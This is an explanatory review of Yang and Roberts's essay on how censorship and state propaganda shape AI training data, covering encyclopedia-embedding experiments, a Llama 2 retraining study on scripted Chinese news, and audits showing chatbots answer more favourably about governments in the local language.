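# Yang and Roberts's "The Authoritarian Data Problem": how censorship and propaganda shape AI

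## What the essay argues

*The Authoritarian Data Problem* is an essay by the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret E. Roberts on how political control of information affects artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared in the *Journal of Democracy* in October 2023 (volume 34, issue 4, pages 141–50). Yang was then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, San Diego, where Roberts is a professor of political science and data science. The essay is about data that cross borders in both directions. Companies in democracies build AI systems using text from countries with heavy censorship and propaganda. The AI systems that autocracies use for repression, in turn, draw on text from democracies, where people can criticise a government openly.

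Training data are the text or other material from which an AI system learns patterns. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on one. A model's output about a politician or a protest depends heavily on what people wrote about them in the training data, although developers adjust the model afterwards.

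*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* defines censorship as "the selective exclusion of information". Self-censorship is holding back what one would otherwise say, for fear of punishment. Propaganda is material that a government produces or pays for to spread its own view. Roberts had already sorted these practices into fear, friction and flooding in a 2018 framework, which *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) summarises. Fear works only if people know that the state may punish them. Friction makes information harder to reach, and flooding buries it under pro-state narratives. Both can work unnoticed, so they are less likely to provoke a backlash. This low visibility also matters for AI, because a developer who downloads a few billion web pages has no record of what people were too afraid to write.

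### From censored text to a chatbot's answers

In the abstract, Yang and Roberts argue that developers racing to build better AI need more and better data, and that their search for it moves information between authoritarian and democratic states. Censorship and propaganda have made the data from authoritarian states more homogeneous. Yang and Roberts conclude that this "can influence the output of AI developed in democracies".

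Homogeneous here means that the text contains a narrower range of views, because censorship removes some views and propaganda multiplies others. Yang and Roberts describe how this happens in an earlier paper, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), which compared AI components built from Chinese-language Wikipedia and from its censored rival, Baidu Baike. According to that paper, governments block websites, delete individual messages, add propaganda, and use intimidation and laws to make people censor themselves. Blocking can also reduce the amount of text written in places where a government has no power to delete it. The paper cites research by Zhang and Zhu on China's 2005 block of Wikipedia, which found that contributions fell even among editors outside the block, who had lost much of their audience.

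The abstract has few examples. Yang (2024) gives some in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, an August blog post for his university's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation that restates the argument for a general audience. He notes that four in five people live in countries that the American organisation Freedom House does not rate as fully free. He describes regimes that fund automated bots and human "astroturfers", who repeat official talking points while posing as ordinary users. Programmers struggle to filter this material out because it looks like free conversation.

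The restatement also depends heavily on a claim about language. According to Yang, more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia, so a developer who wants a model to handle either language must rely largely on text from an internet that one government manages. No single government controls most of the places where people write English. Yang adds that the encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million.

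The shares of speakers are a rougher guide than they look. The Russian figure would be lower if it counted the many people in other former Soviet republics who use Russian as a second language. More importantly, a group's share of speakers can differ from its share of training text. Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Chinese diaspora may write far more or far less of the text that a foreign developer can collect than their numbers suggest, and only examining the datasets would show which.

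In Yang's one example from an actual chatbot, ChatGPT offered more praise for Mao Zedong in Chinese than in English when a user asked why he was a great leader. Yang says the results are even more skewed in other models that take in more non-English text. The example is little more than an illustration, because it rests on a single question that invites praise, and chatbots often vary their answers to the same question. The remark about other models is even harder to interpret because Yang does not name them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how China's regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, so a Chinese company's model might praise Mao because of those rules, regardless of its training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues have since asked chatbots many more questions, in many more languages, in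 *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026).

The first half of the argument starts from a claim that is close to true by definition. If a model learns from text, and the text in some language omits a view, the model has less in that language from which to learn the view. Whether this changes a chatbot's answers is a question of evidence, because several things could prevent it. Developers commonly strip duplicates out of their data, so they might discard the state's text as repetitive. The text might be too small a share of the whole to matter, or later adjustment of the model might remove the effect. A model that learns many languages at once may also carry over into Chinese what it learned from English, in which case a language that one government dominates would be less exposed than Yang and Roberts suppose. Because the claim depends on these questions of fact, the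 essay is right to use "can" in "can influence."

### What open data offer a censor

In the abstract, Yang and Roberts also say that data from democracies provide valuable information for AI that serves repression. Suppose a government wants software that finds and removes subversive posts. The software learns from examples of posts that a censor would delete and posts that a censor would leave alone. After years of repression, people have mostly stopped writing the first kind, so the software has little to learn from. People abroad still write such posts publicly in the same language. This explanation comes from Yang's restatement, where he points out that such regimes have limited access to subversive material on their own internet but can gather it from the democratic world.

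Yang wrote in 2024 that foreign data "could" improve censorship, which is more cautious than the 2023 abstract, where the data "provide" valuable information. The caution is justified, because the claim holds only if dissent is scarce at home, dissent abroad is similar enough for the software to learn from it, and some government or company is using foreign posts in this way. Yang tested the first two conditions in an experiment with Chinese censorship data, but the experiment tested whether foreign data would help a censor and doesn't establish whether censors use them.

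It is doubtful that posts from abroad closely resemble those written inside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, agrees that repression leaves models fewer examples to learn from and that posts from X or Facebook might make up the shortfall. But it warns that political discussion inside China differs in language and style from discussion abroad, and that users keep inventing homophones, euphemisms and puns to get past the filters. A model trained on exiles' plainly worded posts may therefore miss the meaning of coded posts from inside China.

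Both halves of the essay rely on the premise that repression makes text less informative. If that were false, developers in democracies would lose little by using text written under repression, and censors would gain little by looking elsewhere. Each half also needs its own support, because a chatbot's praise of Mao in Chinese, for example, is not evidence about whether a censor's software has learned from Twitter.

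### Who has the advantage

According to a summary on the *Journal of Democracy*'s author page for Roberts, AI will be a stage for geopolitical conflict, and "autocracies have the advantage" because they "vacuum up valuable data from democracies" while democracies inevitably take in data tainted by repression. The abstract does not draw this conclusion.

Yang and Roberts argue that open and closed societies benefit unequally from using each other's data. An open society publishes both praise and criticism of its rulers, and anyone can copy it, including a foreign censor who uses it to improve an AI tool. A closed society publishes only a selection, which distorts the tools that foreign developers build from its text.

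This seems to describe the incentives correctly, but it goes too far in judging who comes out ahead, since nobody has measured the two effects on a common scale and it is not obvious what that scale would be. More favorable chatbot answers about Mao and a higher rate of deletion by censors are different kinds of harm. Open data also causes problems for autocracies. Yang observes that AI trained on uncensored text threatens a censorship regime, and says this is why China banned ChatGPT. A government that wants a good public chatbot of its own has the same problem, because the richest text available to it is the text it keeps from its citizens.

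Even with better data, a censor would still face hard choices. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), a later essay in the same journal, illustrates this with the threshold that any predictive system needs. If officials set it low, the system flags harmless people and causes a backlash, but if they set it high, the system misses real threats. Foreign examples might reduce both kinds of error, but someone must still decide which kind to risk.

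### One phrase, two meanings

The claim that autocracies damage their own AI is the thesis of a later paper by Yang alone, not the main subject of the 2023 essay. Readers who know the phrase "authoritarian data problem" from the later paper may confuse the two, because Yang reused the phrase from the essay.

Yang's solo paper was in circulation before the essay came out. In July 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell discussed it at length in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), using it to argue against the idea that surveillance and machine learning would let dictators see what their subjects think. That August, the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the paper's abstract in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). In it, Yang described a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", a trade-off between repression and information. Yang argued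 that citizens who fear punishment change what they write, which makes the data less useful and AI trained on them perform worse. A later conference abstract by Yang, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, made nearly the same argument in nearly the same words, but called the dilemma "an 'authoritarian data problem'". Purdue University, where Yang now teaches, announced in 2025 that the paper was forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

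In the essay, the phrase covers how data flows between autocracies and democracies affect AI on both sides. In the later paper, it means the shortage of informative data that a regime creates for its own AI. Open data from abroad are valuable to a censor only if the data at home are poor, so the essay's second half depends on the later paper's thesis. But the emphasis is almost opposite. The solo paper leaves readers thinking that repression limits what AI can do for a dictator, while the journal's summary leaves them thinking that dictators are ahead. The two are compatible because, as both papers note, the free world's data can make up part of the loss. Farrell described this as a "hidden dependency" of authoritarian governments on more liberal ones.

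Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, examines how authoritarian institutions shape the behaviour and performance of AI, how AI affects authoritarian politics, and how the interaction between the two affects democracies. Yang's solo paper mainly addresses the first two questions. Of the two papers, only the essay addresses the third.

### The research agenda and the proposed remedy

Yang and Roberts end their abstract by calling on scholars and policymakers to study the two flows together, and by proposing a research agenda on political influences over AI. In the restatement, Yang asks social scientists to use both numbers and close reading to work out how propaganda and repression affect training data, and then to find ways to reduce the effect.

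Yang and Roberts do not think engineers can solve this problem alone. They call changes to algorithms, computing power or the volume of data "insufficient". Their 2021 paper has the best argument for this view. Computer scientists have methods for removing gender or racial bias from a model, but Yang and Roberts asked what an unbiased attitude toward democracy or surveillance would look like, and how anyone would test for it. The closest they could come to an answer was a body of text from which no idea had been excluded in advance. It is difficult to find out afterwards which ideas are missing and put them back.

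This argument is persuasive about omissions but less so about propaganda. Developers can give less weight to a newspaper known to be state-run, but they can't reweight an article that nobody wrote. Yang's own account of censorship also suggests that data from somewhere freer can help a good deal, even though adding more of the same data fails.

The remedy he mentions is the "alignment assembly", which he presents as an early experiment in democratic governance of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project explains in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* that the name comes from assembling ordinary people to discuss what they want from technology, with the aim of aligning it with collective values. The organisation ran its first assemblies in 2023, including one with OpenAI in which about 1,000 Americans were asked to rank the AI risks that worried them most.

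Another project, with the AI company Anthropic, went as far as training a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot's behaviour and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns. For each rule, they estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree with it, then multiplied the two chances to get a score. A rule with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.45, below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so only rules popular with both groups were kept. These rules became a "constitution", a written set of principles, and the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model to follow it. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model tuned on Anthropic's own constitution,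 and did as well on tests of language and mathematics.

That result is real, but it bears only loosely on the authoritarian data problem. The public's rules came in during fine-tuning, after the model had learned from its original text, and they added none of the text that censors had removed. A rule requiring a chatbot to be balanced about Mao helps only if the model has learned more than one view of him. The scoring method also favours uncontroversial views, and views of a ruling party are usually controversial. Democracy Technologies, in *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*, raised more general doubts about the first assemblies: they included only Americans, screened out people who knew nothing about AI, and had not yet directly affected any AI available to the public.

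Some of those limits have since loosened. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and changed its written rules for model behaviour where respondents disagreed with them, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six rounds of deliberation that year, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, and describes turning public priorities into tests for AI models. Tests may be the more promising use, because a panel could write questions that expose differences between a chatbot's answers in two languages even if the panel couldn't fix them. Choosing whom to invite is harder, because the people with the most at stake in a Chinese-language model live mostly in mainland China, and a citizen who won't criticise the government on social media has little reason to do so in an assembly.

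## Controlled comparisons of models trained on censored text

The cleanest way to test whether censored text changes an AI system is to build two systems by the same method and vary only the training text. Yang and Roberts have tried this twice. Their 2021 paper compared systems trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. In 2026, they and five colleagues reported the results of training a language model further on news that the Chinese state had scripted.

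### Two rival encyclopedias

Chinese-language Wikipedia opened in 2001, and the Chinese government blocked it on and off for years. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, launched its online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, in April 2006, after a block on Wikipedia the year before. In May 2015 the government blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia, and it later blocked the other language editions too. Roberts and Jennifer Pan estimated that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. By 2019 Baidu Baike was about 16 times the size of Chinese-language Wikipedia.

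Yang and Roberts also describe very different rules at the two sites. Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and lets editors stay anonymous. Baidu Baike requires editors to register under their real names and reviews every edit before publishing it. Entries on national leaders, politics and the military may cite only government outlets, such as the Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Some subjects have no page at all, including the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown) and the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth movement, the site returned an error.

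Developers of Chinese-language software used text from both Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia, but Baidu Baike was much bigger and gave better results on some tasks. The block on Wikipedia in mainland China therefore also gave developers everywhere a reason to choose the censored text.

### Measuring what a word is associated with

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Before LLMs became dominant, developers often downloaded ready-made embeddings to build other software. Yang and Roberts used embeddings that another research group had trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, Word2Vec, with 300 numbers per word.

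To compare two words, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The score for a word such as "democracy" is:

score = (mean similarity to a set of positive words) − (mean similarity to a set of negative words)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "democracy" in the Wikipedia embeddings has a similarity of 0.30 to "stability", 0.20 to "prosperity", 0.15 to "chaos" and 0.25 to "decline". The mean is 0.25 for the positive words and 0.20 for the negative ones, so the score is 0.05. If the corresponding means in the Baidu Baike embeddings are 0.15 and 0.22, the score is −0.07, which is 0.12 lower. Yang and Roberts averaged such scores over all the words in a category and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the scores to get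 an effect size. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size in this example is −0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Yang and Roberts chose the words with some care, since a researcher who picks them freely can get almost any answer. For most categories, they started from one Chinese word, such as "election", collected the 50 nearest words in each encyclopedia's embeddings, and had native speakers remove those that didn't fit. They then scored each category against two lists. The first, drawn from research on Party propaganda, had 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for chaos and decline. The second was a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words.

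The table gives the effect sizes. A negative number means that the Baidu Baike embeddings are less favourable than the Wikipedia ones.

| Category | Predicted sign | Propaganda words | General evaluative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | − | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | − | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | − | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | − | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Figures the Party denounces | − | −0.91 | 0.50 |
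| Social control | + | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | + | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | + | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | + | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Figures the Party praises | + | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Most of the differences have the predicted sign, but only four categories (democracy, social control, the Party and the leaders it praises) show statistically significant differences on both word lists. For freedom and collective action, the difference is clear on the propaganda words but nearly disappears on the general ones. This may be the most interesting result in the table. In Baidu Baike, freedom is more closely associated with chaos and decline but hardly more with negative words in general, which is roughly how Party propaganda portrays Western democracies.

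The prediction for dissidents and other denounced figures failed on the general list, where Baidu Baike was more favourable to them (0.50). Yang and Roberts suspect that censorship left too little text about these people for the embeddings to form strong associations. They counted links to 18 of them, and Chinese-language Wikipedia had more links than Baidu Baike to two thirds, despite being a sixteenth of its size. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The category is also an odd mixture, grouping the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo with Lin Biao and the Gang of Four, whom the Party denounces and few Wikipedia editors are likely to admire.

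If the explanation is right, a censorship test that checks an AI system for hostile language would catch propaganda against a dissident but miss the deletion of that dissident's page.

A more basic problem is that Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia differ in more than censorship. In 2010–11, about 38% of edits to Chinese-language Wikipedia came from Taiwan, 26% from Hong Kong and only 18% from mainland China. People in Taipei and Beijing might write differently about elections even without censorship. Yang and Roberts concede that they can't isolate its effect. They reply that censorship works in many ways at once, including by shaping who chooses to edit and what editors know, so nobody can observe an uncensored Baidu Baike. They consider Wikipedia the closest stand-in.

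That reply seems fair but incomplete. The block is itself one reason so few mainlanders edit Wikipedia. Embeddings made from the *People's Daily* also differ from Wikipedia's in much the same way as Baidu Baike's do (−0.81 for collective action and 1.39 for the Party), so the publicly written encyclopedia leans in the same direction as the Party's own newspaper. And Baidu Baike's users copied many articles from Wikipedia, which should have made the two more alike. But the effect sizes measure the whole gap between the two encyclopedias, and an unknown part of that gap comes from geography, though the cause makes no difference to a developer deciding which one to download.

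### The headline test

An association between words matters only if it changes what software does, so Yang and Roberts built software that labels news headlines as positive or negative and changed only the embeddings.

Yang and Roberts drew 5,000 training headlines at random from a standard Chinese dataset and had 4,984 left after removing duplicates. In the summer of 2020, they collected 12,628 test headlines containing their political words from Google News. People labelled both sets as positive, negative or neutral. The main results exclude the neutral headlines, which were noisy, so Yang and Roberts trained the models for those results on 2,642 headlines. They represented each headline by the average of its words' embeddings and trained three kinds of classifier. The best was TextCNN, a small neural network, which labelled 82.84% of the test headlines correctly with Baidu Baike embeddings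 and 81.60% with Wikipedia embeddings.

The errors differed, though. With Baidu Baike embeddings, all three classifiers rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than with Wikipedia embeddings, and headlines about Party leaders more positively. In one headline, the Taiwanese president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human labellers and the Wikipedia version of Naive Bayes, the simplest classifier, marked it as positive, but the Baidu Baike version marked it as negative.

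Equal accuracy can hide this kind of slant because accuracy doesn't measure the direction of errors. If a test has 100 headlines about freedom, half positive and half negative, one classifier might mark 15 positive headlines as negative and 5 negative ones as positive, while another does the reverse. Both are 80% accurate, but the first marks 60 headlines as negative and the second marks 40. A similar pattern appeared in the real test, where the Baidu Baike version of Naive Bayes correctly classified a headline asking whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture and the Wikipedia version got it wrong. A developer who chose embeddings by accuracy alone would have chosen Baidu Baike, which was slightly ahead with all three classifiers.

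The classifiers probably depended more on the embeddings because the training headlines came from 15 categories, such as sports, cars, finance and gaming, none of which was domestic politics. A classifier that has seen few labelled examples about protests must rely almost entirely on which words appear near "protest" in the encyclopedia.

The size of the slant depended on the classifier. On freedom headlines, the gap between the two versions was −0.13 with Naive Bayes but only −0.04 with TextCNN. When Yang and Roberts put the neutral headlines back in, TextCNN's gaps on freedom, democracy and collective action were too small to distinguish from zero, while its more positive ratings of the Party and its leaders remained. Yang and Roberts describe their conclusions as largely intact. That is right for the leaders, but the results from TextCNN, the most accurate classifier, only weakly support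 the conclusions about democratic ideas.

A much larger and better system might not inherit the slant. Yang and Roberts thought other pretrained language models probably would, but as of 2021 they had not tested any.

### Adding scripted news to a language model

Waight and six colleagues, including Yang and Roberts, reported six studies of state media control and LLMs in *Nature* in 2026. They searched training data for state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication, whether or not readers can tell. They also trained a model on such text and compared commercial chatbots' answers across languages, first about China and then about 37 countries.

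In study 3, the training experiment, Waight and colleagues took an existing language model and trained it further on a chosen set of documents, a method called additional pretraining. Ideally they would have trained a large commercial model several times on different mixtures of text, but this costs far too much, and the companies don't reveal how they train. They chose Llama 2 13b, a Meta model that anyone can download, with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Its training data contained very little Chinese, and so almost certainly next to no Chinese state-coordinated media.

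They trained three copies, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

- scripted news, meaning newspaper articles that the team's earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government
- unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, a public training dataset, without any documents that overlapped with the state-coordinated ones

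The second set makes the experiment informative because comparing scripted with unscripted news shows whether the scripts affect a model more than ordinary coverage of similar subjects in newspapers that the state also controls. The team admits that it would be unsurprising for a model to praise the government after training on government scripts. The two sets are only roughly matched by subject, because the topics were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics".

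The team saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English. They then asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the base model, which had received only the instruction training, and picked the answer more favourable to China. The win rate is the share of questions on which it picked the retrained model's answer. A rate of 50% would mean no difference, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website.

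The win rate was almost 80% after training on 6,400 scripted documents. It also rose above 50% for the other two kinds of text, but by less, so some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. The gap between the scripted and unscripted copies is therefore a better measure of the effect of scripting than the gap between the scripted copies and the base model.

A win rate measures how often one model's answers are more favourable than another's, but not by how much. The team therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and the copy trained on scripted news again scored highest. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese, give some idea of the size of the differences. The base model and the copy trained on web text both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news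 also answered no, adding that China's socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

Single answers can mislead, however, so the average over 144 questions deserves much more weight than any one of them. For example, when asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the copy trained on general web text gave a more favorable answer than the copy trained on unscripted state-controlled news. The web-text copy's answer was yes, and it described China as having a multi-party system, while the other copy's answer mentioned unfair rules and the need for government approval of candidates.

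Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese text that the base model's blunt reply about autocracy presumably came from text in other languages. So some of what a model learns in English does carry over into Chinese, but in this experiment a few thousand Chinese documents were enough to outweigh it.

After training on the scripted articles, which were in simplified Chinese, the model also became more favourable to China in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. These languages share some of their tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, with simplified Chinese. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones, and answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China. This supports Yang and Roberts's view that a language dominated by one government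 is especially exposed, though languages that share tokens with it are exposed too.

### From a small model to a commercial one

The experiment has one large weakness, which the team points out. A model tends to be influenced most by the text it was trained on last, and here that was the state's text, whereas commercial developers mix such text with everything else. The amounts also differ, with at most 3.3 million tokens in the 6,400 examples and 6.3 trillion in CulturaX alone. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team therefore tells general readers to interpret the result "cautiously". In *Nature*, they call it a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

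Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a later model, to check whether the result was specific to the first model. They reached the same conclusions, including that the effect spread to other languages. This makes a fluke unlikely, but Llama 3.1 8B is smaller than the first model, so the replication doesn't show whether the effect holds in larger models.

In another check, the team translated the instruction training into Chinese, and the effect shrank for all three kinds of text. Companies that sell chatbots around the world have good reason to do instruction training in many languages, and they use far more than the 6,706 examples in this experiment. The experiment may well overstate how much of the effect survives in a finished product.

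The experiment also tests propaganda more directly than censorship. The team added state text to a model's training data but never removed critical text, so the experiment can't show how a chatbot would change if, for example, a page on Tiananmen were missing from that data.

The team addresses doubts about realism mainly by examining commercial models directly. They can't retrain ChatGPT, but their experiment suggests a pattern to look for. If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media in a similar way, the models should answer questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

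## Audits of training data and commercial chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much Chinese state text went into ChatGPT or Claude. Waight and colleagues therefore started with a public dataset of the kind developers use.

### State text in a public dataset

The dataset was CulturaX, whose pages come from Common Crawl, a large web archive that many developers train on. The team compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two collections of state-coordinated media. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A program scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences they shared, and the team counted 0.2 or more as a match. This low threshold allows for the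 menus and adverts that usually appear on a web page alongside an article. Human checkers mostly agreed with the program. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one research assistant saw signs of copying in 85.6% and another in 94.8%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The higher figures matter more because a model learns how to describe Xi Jinping mainly from pages that mention him.

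Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites that carried the same wording, usually in passages rather than whole articles. A developer who removed every page from Xinhua and the *People's Daily* would leave most of this text in place.

Counting by web address gives a much smaller number. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched another public dataset, FineWeb-2, for pages from state media outlets' own websites and found that they made up 0.2% of its Chinese pages. The two results are more consistent than they seem, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, but the match is partly coincidence because the datasets and the lists of sites differ.

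In Good Authority, the team wrote that state-produced news is 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set. For that figure, they counted state media by its wording but Wikipedia by its web address. When they matched both by wording, the ratio was 12, which is still large.

### Phrases that models complete from memory

To test commercial models, the team picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 phrases typical of that other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. Near copies counted as matches, so a model could get seven characters wrong in a twenty-character ending. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases.

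A sentence can plausibly end in many ways after its first ten words. If a model produces the real ending, the phrase was most likely in its training data, and probably many times, since models memorise repeated text more readily. Some endings might be easy to guess because official Chinese is formulaic, but the team estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, and the models completed them at least as often.

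The completions are good evidence that state media text was in the training data, but they don't reliably show how much. The team chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise, so the completion rate isn't an estimate of state media's share of the data. A model could also have learned a slogan from a critic who quoted it.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The Llama 2 experiment had suggested that commercial models would answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team tested this on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered study. They asked each question in both languages, then translated each answer into the other language so that raters could compare the two in one language without knowing which prompt had produced which. On 70 questions about China, nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time.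 On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

The team then used an AI judge to cover more models, with 828 questions about six countries. The judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's more capable model had the wider gap, so scaling up doesn't appear to fix the problem. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

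Because people may not ask chatbots the sort of question that political scientists write, the team repeated the test with 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model's answers were again more favourable to Xi and the Party in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, only 30% were for information or an opinion. Half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work, in which any slant goes out under the user's name.

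### Thirty-seven countries

If media control causes the gap, it should appear in other countries too. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. They asked the models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to the government than the English one. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models tended to be slightly more critical in the local language.

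This is a correlation, and the team didn't measure the training data in those languages. Li and colleagues provide some of the missing measurements. In FineWeb-2, state media account for 8.3% of pages in Turkmen and 7.0% in Serbian written in Latin script, mostly from outlets whose editorial line the state controls. The highest share is in Uyghur, at 17.8%, though that figure covers any government's outlets, not just China's. Norwegian Nynorsk has a similar share to Turkmen, at 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasters. A useful follow-up would test whether the share from state-controlled outlets predicts chatbots' answers better than the press freedom index does.

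### Newer models

By the time *Nature* published these results, the companies had essentially retired the models. The team reran the audits on newer models and posted the results on the project's website. According to the site's *Model Audit* page, they put the same 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and had a panel of six AI judges assess the answers. Every model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

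*Cross-National Audit* shows that the pattern also held across 37 countries. It reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where −1 would mean that the countries fell exactly on a downward line. That is very strong, but it measures how consistently the answers follow press freedom, not how much they change with it.

The newer models also complete more of the state phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, but part of the increase may come from a change in method. The team told the newer models, but not the older ones, to continue the text without commentary. The team also began to count a match anywhere in the answer, but it rescored the older models the same way.

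Refusals are a bigger complication. In the original audits, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. In the rerun, the team dropped any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions about the six countries, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. Their results therefore leave out nearly a quarter of the questions, quite possibly the most sensitive ones.

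### Other explanations for the gap

Ordinary national feeling surely accounts for some of the gap, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do. But it doesn't easily explain the pattern across countries, because national feeling would have to be weak wherever the press is free. It also doesn't explain why scripted news shifted Llama 2's answers more than unscripted news from the same press. A harder problem is that media control itself shapes national feeling, so no audit can cleanly separate their effects. Press freedom is also correlated with wealth and with the amount of text online, either of which might affect a model's answers.

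Another possibility is that models are more positive about everything in Chinese. Lim and Röttger (2026) provide independent evidence on this in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write texts such as letters, reports and stories about 60 political issues, 30 from American news about China and 30 from Chinese news about the United States. They gave each model 36,000 prompts. An AI judge labelled each response as favourable, neutral or critical. They chose the judge by comparing six candidates with human ratings of 500 responses. The table shows the percentage of favourable responses minus the percentage of critical ones.

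| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.6 | 19.0 | −22.2 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.3 | 3.1 | 8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | 28.2 |

In Chinese, the American models become 5 to 7 points more positive about US issues, compared with 17 and 36 points on China issues. A general tendency to be more positive in Chinese can therefore explain only a small part of the shift on China issues. Even that part is doubtful, because the "US issues" include China's panda diplomacy and its cooperation with Russia against the United States, and a favourable response on those topics does not indicate a favourable view of the United States.

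Bias in the AI judge seems a weaker objection. The judge's figure for GPT-3.5, 72.6%, is close to the human raters' 75.3%, although the questions differed somewhat. Waight and colleagues also used a sample of human labels to correct the judge's results, which changed little. One answer in every pair was a translation, which could have revealed which answer was which, but the judge compared each pair once in English and once in Chinese, so any preference for translated prose should roughly cancel out.

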